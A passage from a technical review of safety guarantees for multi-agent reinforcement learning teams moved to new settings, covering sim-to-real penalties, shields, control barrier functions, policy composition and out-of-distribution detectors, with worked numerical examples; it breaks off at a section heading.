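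and looks for the policy with the highest reward that keeps this larger cost within the budget. If the simulators agree about a gentle turn but not about a sharp one at speed, the policy has to use up some of its budget on every sharp turn. In simulated tests on three walking tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep within the budget.

If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term for every state and action, the real expected cost stays within $d$. This guarantee limits only the average cost, with later costs discounted, so accidents can still happen. If $d$ is 0.01 collisions per run, for example, about one run in a hundred can end in a collision.

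The argument is weakest in assuming that $\lambda v$ is large enough. Assuming that the real physics is close to the average of the simulators, As and colleagues prove a version of this, but their limit includes a term for the remaining mismatch, which adding simulators doesn't remove. In the example with two routes, all the simulators make the same mistake, so comparing their predictions can't reveal it.

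The operator has to choose $\lambda$. The paper recommends starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the cost measured there is close to the budget. The first run therefore relies on a judgement that the starting value is cautious enough.

The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car (five real runs per policy) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten). On the Go1, a step counted as a cost if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs may hit each other. On both robots, policies trained with plain domain randomisation stayed within the cost budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in the real runs, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it in both. The Go1 completed all its runs without falling.

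Simpler precautions did not work. Training with a budget of zero still produced policies that broke the real limit on the car, because the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the tighter budget even in simulation. Randomising the throttle over a much wider range didn't help either in a simulated version of the task. Conditions for the real car were favourable, though. A motion-capture system tracked it, the obstacles stood still, and every run began from roughly the same place.

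### A simplified model and a controller that follows commands

Many developers split control between the policy, which issues commands such as "tilt forward by ten degrees", and a conventional low-level controller, which carries them out. They can then train the policy in a simplified model where every command takes effect immediately. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) derives how much this simplification can reduce safety.

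Their result concerns the difference between the commanded and actual tilt, known as the tracking error. It assumes that the average error $e_t$ at step $t$ satisfies

$$e_t \le \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \beta\, (\text{average change in the command})$$

Here $\alpha$, which is below 1, is the share of the old error that remains after one step, and $\beta$ is how much of each new change turns into error. Suppose the policy stays safe for a whole run of the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then the full system stays safe for a whole run with probability at least

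$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, $D$ limits the total change in the commands over the run, and $L$ measures how strongly a tracking error affects the vehicle's next position and speed.

The proof compares the two systems step by step. At each step, the chance that the real vehicle departs from the simplified model is at most $L$ times the tracking error. An initial error of $e_0$ shrinks to $\alpha e_0$, then $\alpha^2 e_0$ and so on, so these errors sum to at most $e_0/(1-\alpha)$. Every change in the command adds an error that fades in the same way. Summing the bounds for all the steps gives the last term of the formula.

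As an invented example, suppose a drone has $\delta$ = 1%, $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.5, an initial error of 2 degrees and an $L$ of 0.1 percentage points per degree. If its commands change by a total of 36 degrees over a ten-second flight, the last term is 4% and the drone stays safe with probability at least 95%. With a slower controller that keeps 90% of its error at each step, this guaranteed probability drops to 79%. Longer flights also weaken the bound because $D$ keeps growing. At the same rate of change, the guaranteed probability is at most 77% for a one-minute flight, and the formula gives no guarantee for a five-minute flight.

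An operator can measure $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $e_0$ by sending commands to the real vehicle and recording its response. $D$ has to come from the commands the policy issues on the real system, because the policy may issue more corrections when a drone responds late. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model would be exactly right if tracking were perfect, so it does not account for errors in modeling drag or wind.

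Rabiei and colleagues tested one policy on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone had to fly to a point on the edge of the permitted area without crossing the edge. They varied how fast the low-level controller responds (its natural frequency) and how well it suppresses oscillation (its damping), and ran 100 flights per setting. Violations occurred only when the natural frequency was 5 radians per second or less and the damping was 0.6 or less. They could not separate the effect of changing commands, because the policy's commands depend on how the drone responds.

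This supports the idea that good tracking preserves safety, but it doesn't test the formula. $L$ is finite only if random disturbances blur the effect of small errors, and the equations for the simulated drone contain no disturbances, so even a tiny tracking error is certain to change the next state. In addition, the theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a run, while the training program limited roughly the share of steps that were unsafe. The program's 2.5% limit would let a drone spend one step in forty out of bounds on every flight.

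### What a team would add

Both SPiDR and the bound for simplified models concern a single agent. In principle, an operator could treat a team as one agent whose action is the joint action and apply the same formulas to the joint policy, but they would then have to include every agent's errors. If the disturbances on five drones are independent and each drone's tracking term is 4%, the team's term can reach 20%.

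Drones also affect one another physically. The bound for simplified models assumes that a drone's position has no effect on how its tilt responds to the controller. This assumption fails when one drone flies under another, because the upper drone pushes air down, which can tilt the lower one. One late drone can also make its neighbours change their commands, which increases $D$ for all of them.

New partners are a bigger problem for SPiDR. The robots in the earlier corridor example trained together and always keep right. Simulators with different friction may all predict that an oncoming robot will keep right, so their predictions barely differ and the penalty is close to zero. If the operator then brings in a robot that keeps left, it collides with an oncoming robot that keeps right. To cover this case, the simulators would have to differ in the partners' behaviour as well as the physics.

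### Stored policies for a new objective

An operator may also want to change what a team is working towards while the physics stays the same. Traffic signals, for example, might give priority to short queues in the morning and to short waits at night. Successor features are a way to reuse old policies for this purpose. They require a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features:

$$r = \phi \cdot w$$

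The vector $\phi$ contains the features, such as parcels delivered and battery saved, and $w$ contains their weights. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of these features under that policy. The policy's value for any weights is $\psi^\pi \cdot w$, so it can be computed for new weights without running the policy again. For example, a robot expected to deliver 4 parcels and save 2 units of battery is worth 10 points at weights of 2 and 1, and 8 points at weights of 1 and 2.

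A single agent can also combine several stored policies. For each possible action, it looks up the best value that any stored policy would achieve after that action, then takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that the combined policy performs at least as well as every stored policy.

The obvious extension to a team is to let each agent do this by itself. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, show that the guarantee then no longer holds. Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle, and the operator has two stored joint policies. In policy A, robot 1 goes first and robot 2 waits. In policy B, they do the reverse. A robot that goes while the other waits delivers 4 parcels and saves 2 units of battery, and the one that waits delivers 1 and saves 4. If both go, they block each other, deliver nothing and save 1 unit each. If both wait,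 they deliver nothing and save 4 each. With weights of 2 and 1, the scores are:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's score | Robot 2's score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits (policy A) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Waits | Goes (policy B) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Goes | Goes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Waits | Waits | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Robot 1 estimates that going is worth up to 10 under policy A and waiting is worth up to 6 under policy B, so it goes. Robot 2 makes the same comparison with the policies reversed and also goes. The team scores 2, far below the score of either stored policy. Each robot's estimate of 10 was correct for the old partner, which waited, but the new partner is also choosing from the stored policies.

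Zhao and Li's own example is subtler because each agent's reward depends only on its own action, and the agents affect each other only through the next state. One agent's expected score is 134 points, but it gets 93 because its partner's choice leads them both to a different state. The team scores 268, while the stored policies score 287 and 213. The paper describes such a team as worse than every stored policy. That is true of the robots in the aisle, but this example shows only that a team can do worse than the best stored policy.

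If each agent's movement and reward depend only on its own actions, its estimates remain correct whatever the others do. Zhao and Li tested two agents that sometimes tried to enter the same cells on a small grid. When the agents could pass through each other, recombining separately scored 38.8 and switching the whole team together scored 31.5. When every attempt to enter the same cell caused a collision, recombining separately scored 7.1 and switching together scored 31.2.

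### Switching the whole team at once

Under whole-team switching, all agents follow the same stored joint policy at any moment. In each state, the team takes the next step of the stored policy with the highest value there. In the aisle, the team would pick A or B and score 16.

Zhao and Li prove by induction on the number of steps left that switching to the best stored policy at each step is never worse than following any single stored policy. With no steps left, all policies are equal. Suppose the claim holds with $t$ steps left. A team with $t+1$ steps left takes one step of the best stored policy. From the state it reaches, switching is at least as good as continuing with that policy, so the whole run is at least as good as following that policy from the start. The estimates are valid because each one describes a complete team acting together.

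The agents must also agree on which policy is best. The rule depends on the full state, which an agent with only its own sensors doesn't know. If two agents choose different policies, they mix policies again, so a real team would need a central controller or reliable messages to switch together. The rule can only choose among complete stored policies, which may not include a suitable one when agents have different objectives.

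In this work, "safe" means that the new team earns at least as much reward as the best stored one. A safe team can still have accidents. Suppose stored policy A makes 100 deliveries with one collision, and stored policy B makes 90 with none. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 5, A scores 95 and B scores 90, so the team follows A and meets the guarantee even though it has a collision.

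The guarantee can also fail if the features leave out part of the reward. In the grid experiment, the stored estimates didn't include the collision penalty. With four stored policies, whole-team switching scored 31.2 even when collisions were certain. After Zhao and Li added a policy that sent both agents to the same area, the score dropped to 7.1, because the new policy's estimate ignored collisions and so looked best. An operator therefore has to run each stored joint policy in the target setting and check that its estimated value matches the reward it earns there, including collision penalties.

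The largest test simulated 196 traffic signals on a grid modelled on Manhattan. It included MA-USFA, a learned method that trains a selector in advance to choose a stored policy for each agent.

| Objective | Method | Reward | Trips completed | Mean wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all signals | Whole team switches | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Same for all signals | Each signal recombines | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
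| Same for all signals | MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different for each signal | Whole team switches | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different for each signal | Each signal recombines | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different for each signal | MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The two fixed rules scored about the same, and Zhao and Li don't claim that either is better here. The collapse seen on the small grid did not occur, although traffic from one junction affects the next. However, whole-team switching scored 2032 with one stored policy but 1993 with five. This is hard to reconcile with the guarantee, under which adding policies can't lower the value below that of the first one if the estimates are correct. Zhao and Li attribute the drop to the same kind of overvalued policy as on the grid, but it is only 2%, and the paper gives no margins of error for it.

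MA-USFA did best, but it has no such proof. Zhao and Li argue that it can only improve on separate recombination because its training starts from that method and then raises the team's value. This argument assumes that the training works as intended. On the small grid, MA-USFA sometimes scored slightly below whole-team switching, for example 30.7 against 31.2.

### A correct plan and imperfect controllers

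New instructions raise a different problem, since agents can fail to carry out a correct plan. The central planner in *SpecMAGIC* divides an instruction into subtasks and can handle requirements that involve several agents, such as one robot inspecting an area before another enters, or two being in the loading bay at the same time.

The paper proves that any plan the planner returns satisfies the instruction, provided the agents carry out their subtasks as planned. It also proves that if a suitable plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the planner keeps searching. The second proof relies on there being finitely many combinations of subtasks, so each attempt has at least some fixed chance of extending a correct partial plan. For teams of ten, planning took about nine seconds on average.

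These proofs concern the logic of the plan. The planner checks that no agent has to reach a place that the instruction forbids at that moment, but it doesn't account for distances, speeds or crowding. The learned controllers have to handle those, and no proof covers the controllers. They were trained by trial and error, with penalties for collisions and for entering forbidden areas.

In simulated tests with three agents, the team violated between 4% and 10% of finite instructions, depending on the type of instruction. With instructions to keep visiting certain places indefinitely, up to 16% of runs ended in a violation. Small error rates on individual subtasks can add up to violation rates like these over a whole plan.

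The planner's theorem remains true in a new setting because it doesn't depend on the physics. To use it there, the operator needs a working link to the central planner and sensors that correctly report which areas each agent has reached. The operator also has to measure how often the controllers violate a subtask there, with the number of agents that will be deployed. Teams with more agents than in training did noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to crowding and unfamiliar observations.

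## What can a shield guarantee while the team is running?

The SpecMAGIC teams broke rules even when their plan was correct, because no proof covered the networks that carried it out. A shield that lets through only safe actions keeps the team safe whatever actions the policy outputs, even random ones. An operator can therefore retrain the policy or move it to a new setting without proving anything about its networks, but the guarantee holds only if the shield's model describes the target setting correctly.

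Some shields are a few fixed rules, like those that override posted speeds on the Nashville signs, while others are computed.

### Computing a shield for two robots

In this invented example, two robots face each other in a corridor one cell wide. At each step, each robot either moves forward one cell or brakes. A moving robot that brakes slides one more cell and then stops. The safety rule is that the robots never collide.

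The shield has to look more than one step ahead here. Suppose both robots stand still with two free cells between them. If both go, they end up face to face in adjacent cells, but they haven't collided yet. Even a braking robot slides one cell, so they will crash on the next step unless the shield blocks the first move.

To find such traps, a program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without a collision. It then removes every state from which the team can't be sure of staying in the set, and repeats this with the smaller set:

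$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some joint action leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the team can stay safe forever. It is known as the winning region. The shield permits a joint action only if every state that could follow is in $W$. In the corridor, the first round removes all states with fewer free cells than moving robots, since each moving robot needs one cell to stop. The second round removes nothing. If both robots are standing still, the shield's rules are:

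| Free cells between the robots | What the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Both must stay |
| 2 or 3 | Either robot may go, but not both |
| 4 or more | Both may go |

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) extended this method from single agents to teams. They write the safety rule in linear temporal logic and treat the calculation as a game against the environment, hence the name "winning region". The model can be coarse. In their corridor example, where robots stop instantly, it tracks only the distance between the two robots, not their goals. When the shield has to correct a joint action, it changes as few robots' actions as possible.

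### From one central shield to several

A central shield checks the team's joint action. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested one with two agents on four small maps. Without a shield, trained agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation, depending on the map. With the shield they had none, and on three of the four maps they also reached their targets in fewer steps. When a higher collision penalty was used instead of a shield, agents trained with a simpler learning method still collided, and on two maps they avoided the penalty by not pursuing their targets.

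Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states and actions, so the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the floor into blocks (of 3 × 3 cells, for example) and gives each block its own shield for whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross into another block only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise waits. Factored shields worked with four agents. Over 20,000 training episodes, there were no collisions with shields in either of two navigation tasks, compared with about 207 and 14,419 without them. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

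Borders between blocks cause delays. When one robot follows another out of a block, the shield has to hold the second robot because the first may be turned back at the border and remain in the cell ahead. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) avoids this with shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, and shields merge when agents come close and split again when the agents separate. To keep this fast, the method computes shields only a fixed number of steps ahead and recomputes them as the agents move.

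On grid maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and agents with dynamic shields took fewer steps. In a simulation with continuous movement, shielded teams of up to 12 agents also had no collisions, while teams of 12 that received only penalties averaged between 27 and 44 collisions. However, if all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield and require as much computation as one.

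The limited lookahead also means that safety isn't ensured indefinitely, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. In the corridor, a shield that looks one step ahead would let both robots go with two free cells between them. Xiao and colleagues prove that the team is safe within each stretch of steps, but not that the next stretch begins in a state with a safe way out. The lookahead has to cover at least the time the robots need to stop.

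### One shield per agent

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent a shield that uses only what that agent can observe. Their main example is a line of cars in which learned agents drive every car except the one in front. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates. The gap has to stay above 0 and below 200 m.

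Each car's shield is responsible for the gap ahead and is calculated on the assumption that no car will hit its car from behind. Without this assumption, the calculation finds no valid shield for most of the cars, because a car hit from behind can be damaged, and in the model a damaged car comes to a standstill and can no longer control its gap to the car ahead. The assumption is justified because the car behind has a shield that guarantees it. The rearmost car doesn't need the assumption, so the proof starts with that car and moves forward one car at a time.

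Separate shields take much less time to compute than a central one. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. Separate shields for ten cars with the full 200 m gap took only 6.5 seconds, because all the cars can use copies of one shield.

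The shield's effect on performance varied. The cars are supposed to keep their gaps short. The best unshielded policy had a lower cost than the shielded one, 16,854 against 26,435, but it drove so close that it risked a crash. In a second test, ten units in a chemical plant had to buy material cheaply without overflowing or running dry. Here the shielded team had a lower cost than the unshielded one, 172 against 291.

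This method needs an order in which each agent relies only on those before it. The robots in the corridor have a different problem. With two free cells between them, either robot may go but not both, as with the two cars at the earlier crossing. Shields that have to be safe whatever the other robot does must therefore make both stay.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with contracts, each a set of commitments with one for each agent. For example, a contract could commit robot 2 to waiting, so that robot 1's shield can let robot 1 go. A program looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination keeps all the commitments and leads to a state where such sets can be found again. Because the program checks all the commitments together, agents can each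 rely on the others' commitments. A separate learning algorithm then tries the contracts that pass this check during training and favours those that bring the most reward.

In one of the six simulated tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third walks through. The third agent must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. Without a contract, its shield has to allow for the others stepping off the plates, so it keeps the agent out of the doorways altogether. The agent can pass if a contract keeps the other two on their plates.

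In three of the six tasks, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the safety rule. In the other three, contracts raised the reward close to that of a shielded central controller. The tasks were small, with only two or three controlled agents, but the program still examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task, of which between 1 and 390 passed.

### When agents see only part of the floor

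A local shield also has to work with incomplete information. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds shields for agents that can't communicate. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. There may be no such action, because even standing still can be unsafe if another agent could move into the same cell.

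The table shows results on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where each agent chose randomly among its permitted actions. The cautious shield uses one rule for all situations, while the permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations.

| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No safe action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
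| 2 | 1 cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | None | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, but the cautious one mostly prevented them by keeping the agents still. The permissive one let them move, but with three agents that could see only one cell, it ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. Letting them see one more cell reduced this to 2.2%, so better sensors can help a shield more than a better policy can. Runs that ended up without a safe action don't count as collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something. As in the drone model of Farooq and Iqbal, neighbouring agents that swap cells don't count as colliding either.

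### Safety margins for continuous motion

Real vehicles don't move in cells, and a grid fine enough to describe their motion can have too many states for a shield calculation. A control barrier function is a formula that does the same job for continuous motion. It is a number $h$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may choose any action under which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

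where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

Suppose two vehicles approach each other on a straight track and must stay at least 2 m apart. The margin $h$ is their distance minus 2 m, and it shrinks at their combined speed. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the condition limits that speed to half the margin per second. At a distance of 22 m the margin is 20 m, so they may approach at up to 10 m/s. At 6 m the limit is 2 m/s. If they start 22 m apart and always approach as fast as the condition allows, they still have 2.7 m of margin after four seconds.

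If the policy proposes 8 m/s for each vehicle when they are 22 m apart, their combined speed of 16 m/s exceeds the limit of 10 m/s for that distance. The controller then switches to the closest permitted speeds, 5 m/s each. Each vehicle can also do this by itself if both use half the combined limit, so they need to measure the distance between them but don't have to negotiate.

The example assumes that vehicles can change speed instantly. If their brakes together can reduce the approach speed by only 2 m/s each second, stopping from 10 m/s takes 25 m, but the margin is only 20 m. They can stop within that margin only if their approach speed is at most about 8.9 m/s. The formula for $h$ must therefore subtract the braking distance, just as the grid shield had to allow for sliding. In a larger team, every pair of vehicles adds a condition, and a vehicle with others both in front and behind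 may have no acceleration that satisfies them all.

In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a control barrier function prevented all collisions in teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents. In one task, it earned about the same reward as their dynamic shield with 4 agents and somewhat less with 12 (−138 against −129), though that difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

Finding a suitable $h$ by hand is hard for complicated vehicles and large teams, so some researchers train a neural network to provide it. Training rewards the network for satisfying the condition at many sampled states, which doesn't establish that the condition holds between them. Brorholt and colleagues raise this objection to a 2021 method by Qin and colleagues, in which agents learn such functions along with their policies, and write that the method encourages safety but doesn't guarantee it. To prove safety with a learned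 $h$, an engineer would have to verify the condition over the whole range of states, using tools like those described earlier for single decisions.

### Safe but stuck

If the two corridor robots stop with one free cell or none between them, the shield makes both stay there forever, because they can't reverse. This deadlock doesn't break the rule, which only forbids collisions.

A designer can make deadlock a forbidden state. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, two trains meet on a single track, and the safety rule is that no train ever becomes deadlocked. The shield then has to act before the trains block each other, for example by holding one back until the other has passed. This kind of shield cannot enforce a rule that every robot must arrive eventually, because no finite wait breaks that rule. It can enforce a deadline, such as arriving within two minutes, by excluding states from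 which a robot can no longer arrive in time.

The policy can also cause a standstill when a safe way forward exists. Suppose a policy has no memory and always picks its highest-ranked action, which is to move, but the shield makes the robot stay. If nothing else moves, the next observation is the same, so the policy proposes the same action again, possibly indefinitely. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalise agents during training whenever the shield corrects them, which teaches them to propose something else. In zero-shot deployment, agents no longer learn from these corrections.

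Overrides can also lead the team into states that the policy never reached in training. The safety guarantee still holds there, but the policy may perform poorly, like the Overcooked agents that stood in a corner. When Yang and Yoshida added their permissive shield to a policy trained without one, however, it reached its targets about as often as a policy trained with the shield. Their test used a 3 × 3 grid with two agents, which has few unfamiliar states. Training with the shield should help in larger settings, but if the operator has to change the shield for the target setting, its overrides will change too.

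### When the model doesn't match the setting

If the floor in the target setting is smoother, a braking robot might slide two cells instead of one. With two free cells between the robots, the old shield still lets one of them move toward the other. That robot moves one cell, brakes, slides two more and hits the other robot. The shield worked as designed, but its model is wrong. All the shields above can fail this way. Adalat and colleagues, for instance, require a model that includes every state that can follow each action.

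A shield that uses a learned model depends on the accuracy of that model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues also tested dynamic shields with a small neural network that had learned how the agents move. With eight agents, more than 90% of steps were free of collisions, which is far from a guarantee. The agents in this test had no brake, so the result doesn't show how many collisions were due to errors in the learned model.

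Late sensor readings can break the guarantee even if the model of the motion is perfect. Suppose the readings in the corridor are one step old, and both robots stand still with four free cells between them. The shield correctly lets both move. One step later they are moving with two free cells left and need to brake immediately. But the shield still receives the old reading of two stationary robots four cells apart, so it lets both continue, and they crash on the next step. An engineer can build a known delay into the model, but the robots must then keep larger gaps. The guarantee then holds for delays up to the modeled one, so the operator has to measure the longest delay in the target setting rather than the average.

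The model also sets limits on what uncontrolled agents can do. In the line of cars, the front car isn't driven by a learned agent, but it is modeled as braking at 2 m/s² at most, like the others. If two cars drive at 20 m/s and the second starts braking one second after the first, a gap of just over 20 m is enough. If the first car can brake at 8 m/s² and the second only at 2 m/s², the gap has to be more than 95 m. An operator who moves the shield to a road where the front car can brake harder than modeled must recompute the shield.

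A shield can't guarantee safety against some kinds of uncontrolled behaviour. If one of the corridor robots ignores the shield and keeps going, the other can't prevent a collision, because it can't back away. Its shield can guarantee only that its own robot will be standing still when they collide.

New partners are a particular problem for contracts because a contract can act as a private convention, like keeping left or right. If two robots come from teams with opposite contracts, each shield may let its own robot go on the assumption that the other will wait, even though both contracts are certified. An operator who mixes suppliers must therefore ensure that all robots use the same contract.

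### Reusing a charging policy on new power grids

If the safety layer has a separate model of the setting, an operator can keep the policy and rebuild that model. *HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation with electric cars that charge at home. Each charger is an agent, and all chargers share one policy. Once an hour, the policy sets how fast each charger charges its car or how much power it feeds back into the grid. The voltage at every household has to stay between 95% and 105% of its normal value, and it drops if too many cars charge at once.

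Before the chargers act, a filter predicts the voltages:

$$\hat v = v_{\text{last}} + J a$$

Here $v_{\text{last}}$ contains the latest measured voltages and $a$ the proposed actions of all chargers. The matrix $J$ describes how strongly each charger affects the voltage at each point of the grid, and engineers can calculate it from the grid's layout and the resistance of its lines. If the filter detects a risk, it uses $J$ to choose which chargers to adjust and in which direction. A learned risk model sets only the maximum size of the adjustments. In a test on the smallest grid, Wang and colleagues let a learned model influence the direction as well. With the same limit on adjustments, violations rose from 1.58% to 7.10%, although the reward was higher.

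For the transfer test, they trained a policy on a grid with eight transformers and 1,236 cars, then copied the policy and the risk model unchanged to three other grids. They rebuilt $J$ from each new grid's data. The table gives the share of hourly household voltages outside the permitted range, with the filter on.

| Target grid | Transferred policy | Policy trained on that grid |
|---|---|---|
| 16 transformers, 2,239 cars | 0.75% | 0.94% |
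| 32 transformers, 3,218 cars | 0.57% | 0.51% |
| IEEE33, a standard test grid | 1.64% | 1.87% |

The transferred policy did about as well as the policies trained on each grid. The differences on the two larger grids mean little, because separately trained policies varied by more than that. Both grids also contain the original one and use the same settings, so they are an easy test. On IEEE33, which has a different layout and operating conditions, the filter cut the transferred policy's violations from 3.57% to 1.64% but also reduced its reward considerably.

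The filter greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On the largest grid, a violation rate of 0.57% amounts to about 440 violations a day, counting each household and hour separately. Violations can remain because the filter can change each action only by a limited amount, its formula is an approximation, and the program stops after ten rounds of corrections. A final rule that makes sure cars are charged in time for departure can also reverse a correction. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the voltage is safe in every hour. The filter also had accurate data on each grid's lines in these simulations, and a power company's records may be less reliable.

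After 25 days of extra training on the largest grid, the transferred policy's reward improved but its safety got worse. Its safety score, which combines how often violations occur with how large the worst one is, rose from 0.338 to 0.415 (lower is better). An operator who fine-tunes a policy after a transfer therefore has to measure its violations again, even if the filter hasn't changed.

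## How can an operator tell that the team has left familiar conditions, and what should happen then?

A runtime monitor could detect the smooth floor that made the corridor shield fail in the previous section, because braking robots slide further there than the shield's model predicts. The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work, but too many false alarms would keep the team from doing its job.

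Checking that the system is within its written operating conditions is not enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that a system can be within those conditions and still meet something it never learned. For a car built to read European traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may have included too few examples of it.

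A team can leave familiar conditions in three ways, and each needs a different detector. The state may be unfamiliar, as when more model cars reach a merge than in any training run. The state may be familiar but lead to an unexpected result, as when a car steers normally into a bend and slides wide. Or a teammate may behave differently from those in training, for example by taking a gap where the training teammates would have waited.

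### Unfamiliar states

The simplest detector records the average and usual spread of each reading during training, and raises an alarm when a reading is too far from its average. It misses unusual combinations of readings that may each be normal alone, such as high speed and sharp steering. It also misses unusual sequences, such as a position reading that jumps back and forth within its normal range.

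DEEDEE, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) present in *DEEDEE*, deals with sequences by looking at the last ten values of each reading. It reduces them to two numbers. One is their average, which reveals a lasting shift, such as a distance sensor that reads 5 cm too far. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

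The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. $k$ equals $s$ when the reading is steady and drops towards zero when it fluctuates. DEEDEE then passes both numbers to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the training data at random until each point is alone. An unusual point needs fewer splits, so it gets a higher anomaly score. Each reading has its own forest, and the final score is the average over all readings, so a fault in one of a model car's 32 inputs would affect only 1/32 of the score.

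Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794 features for each reading. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random moment with a fault than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In twelve tests with distorted sensor readings, DEEDEE averaged 0.86 and DEXTER 0.81.

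DEEDEE did much worse when the physics changed. In four of five tests on a simulated robot arm with severe changes to its motors or the forces on it, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while a detector that predicts the next state scored between 0.95 and 0.99. These four results contradict the paper's claim that DEEDEE closely rivals that detector even in hard conditions.

### Familiar states, unexpected consequences

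To detect changed physics, a monitor needs a prediction to compare with what happens. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) run the finished policy in the training environment and train five networks on the recorded transitions. Each network compresses the next state into a short code and learns to rebuild it from that code and the current state. The networks rebuild the next state accurately for common transitions and badly for rare ones. The researchers then run the policy for longer and record the networks' errors as a calibration set. In use, the detector computes each network's error after every step and raises an alarm if all five exceed a threshold taken from this set.

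Choosing the threshold is mostly a matter of ranking. Suppose an engineer with a single prediction network drives a model car for 9,999 steps, about 17 minutes, and the largest error is 1.2 cm. If conditions stay the same, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,000, so

$$P(\text{next error is the largest}) \le \frac{1}{9{,}999 + 1} = 0.01\%$$

An alarm threshold of 1.2 cm therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01%. This method, called conformal prediction, works for any network, however poor its predictions, but it assumes that the order of the readings carries no information. Successive readings from a moving car are related, so the engineer should collect more than 17 minutes of data, on several days.

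Calibrating the detector on normal data can limit only false alarms. The detection rate depends on how large the errors become after a change, and the calibration set contains no such errors. Prashant and colleagues guarantee a detection rate by setting the threshold very low. For a rate of 95%, they choose the value that 95% of normal errors exceed. If a change never makes errors smaller, at least 95% of the errors after it will also exceed the threshold, but each network will flag 95% of normal steps too.

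According to the paper, a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, so its method uses five networks to reduce them. Requiring all five to agree before raising an alarm also weakens the guarantee. If each network misses 5% of changed steps, the group can miss up to 25%, because the networks may miss different steps.

The measured accuracy is more informative than the guarantee. The AUROC for detecting changed dynamics was between 0.73 and 0.81 in four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each, half of them unchanged. This was better than the two rival methods designed for such changes, but still far from perfect. Predicting two steps ahead instead of one made detection more accurate but delayed each alarm.

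### What eight detectors missed

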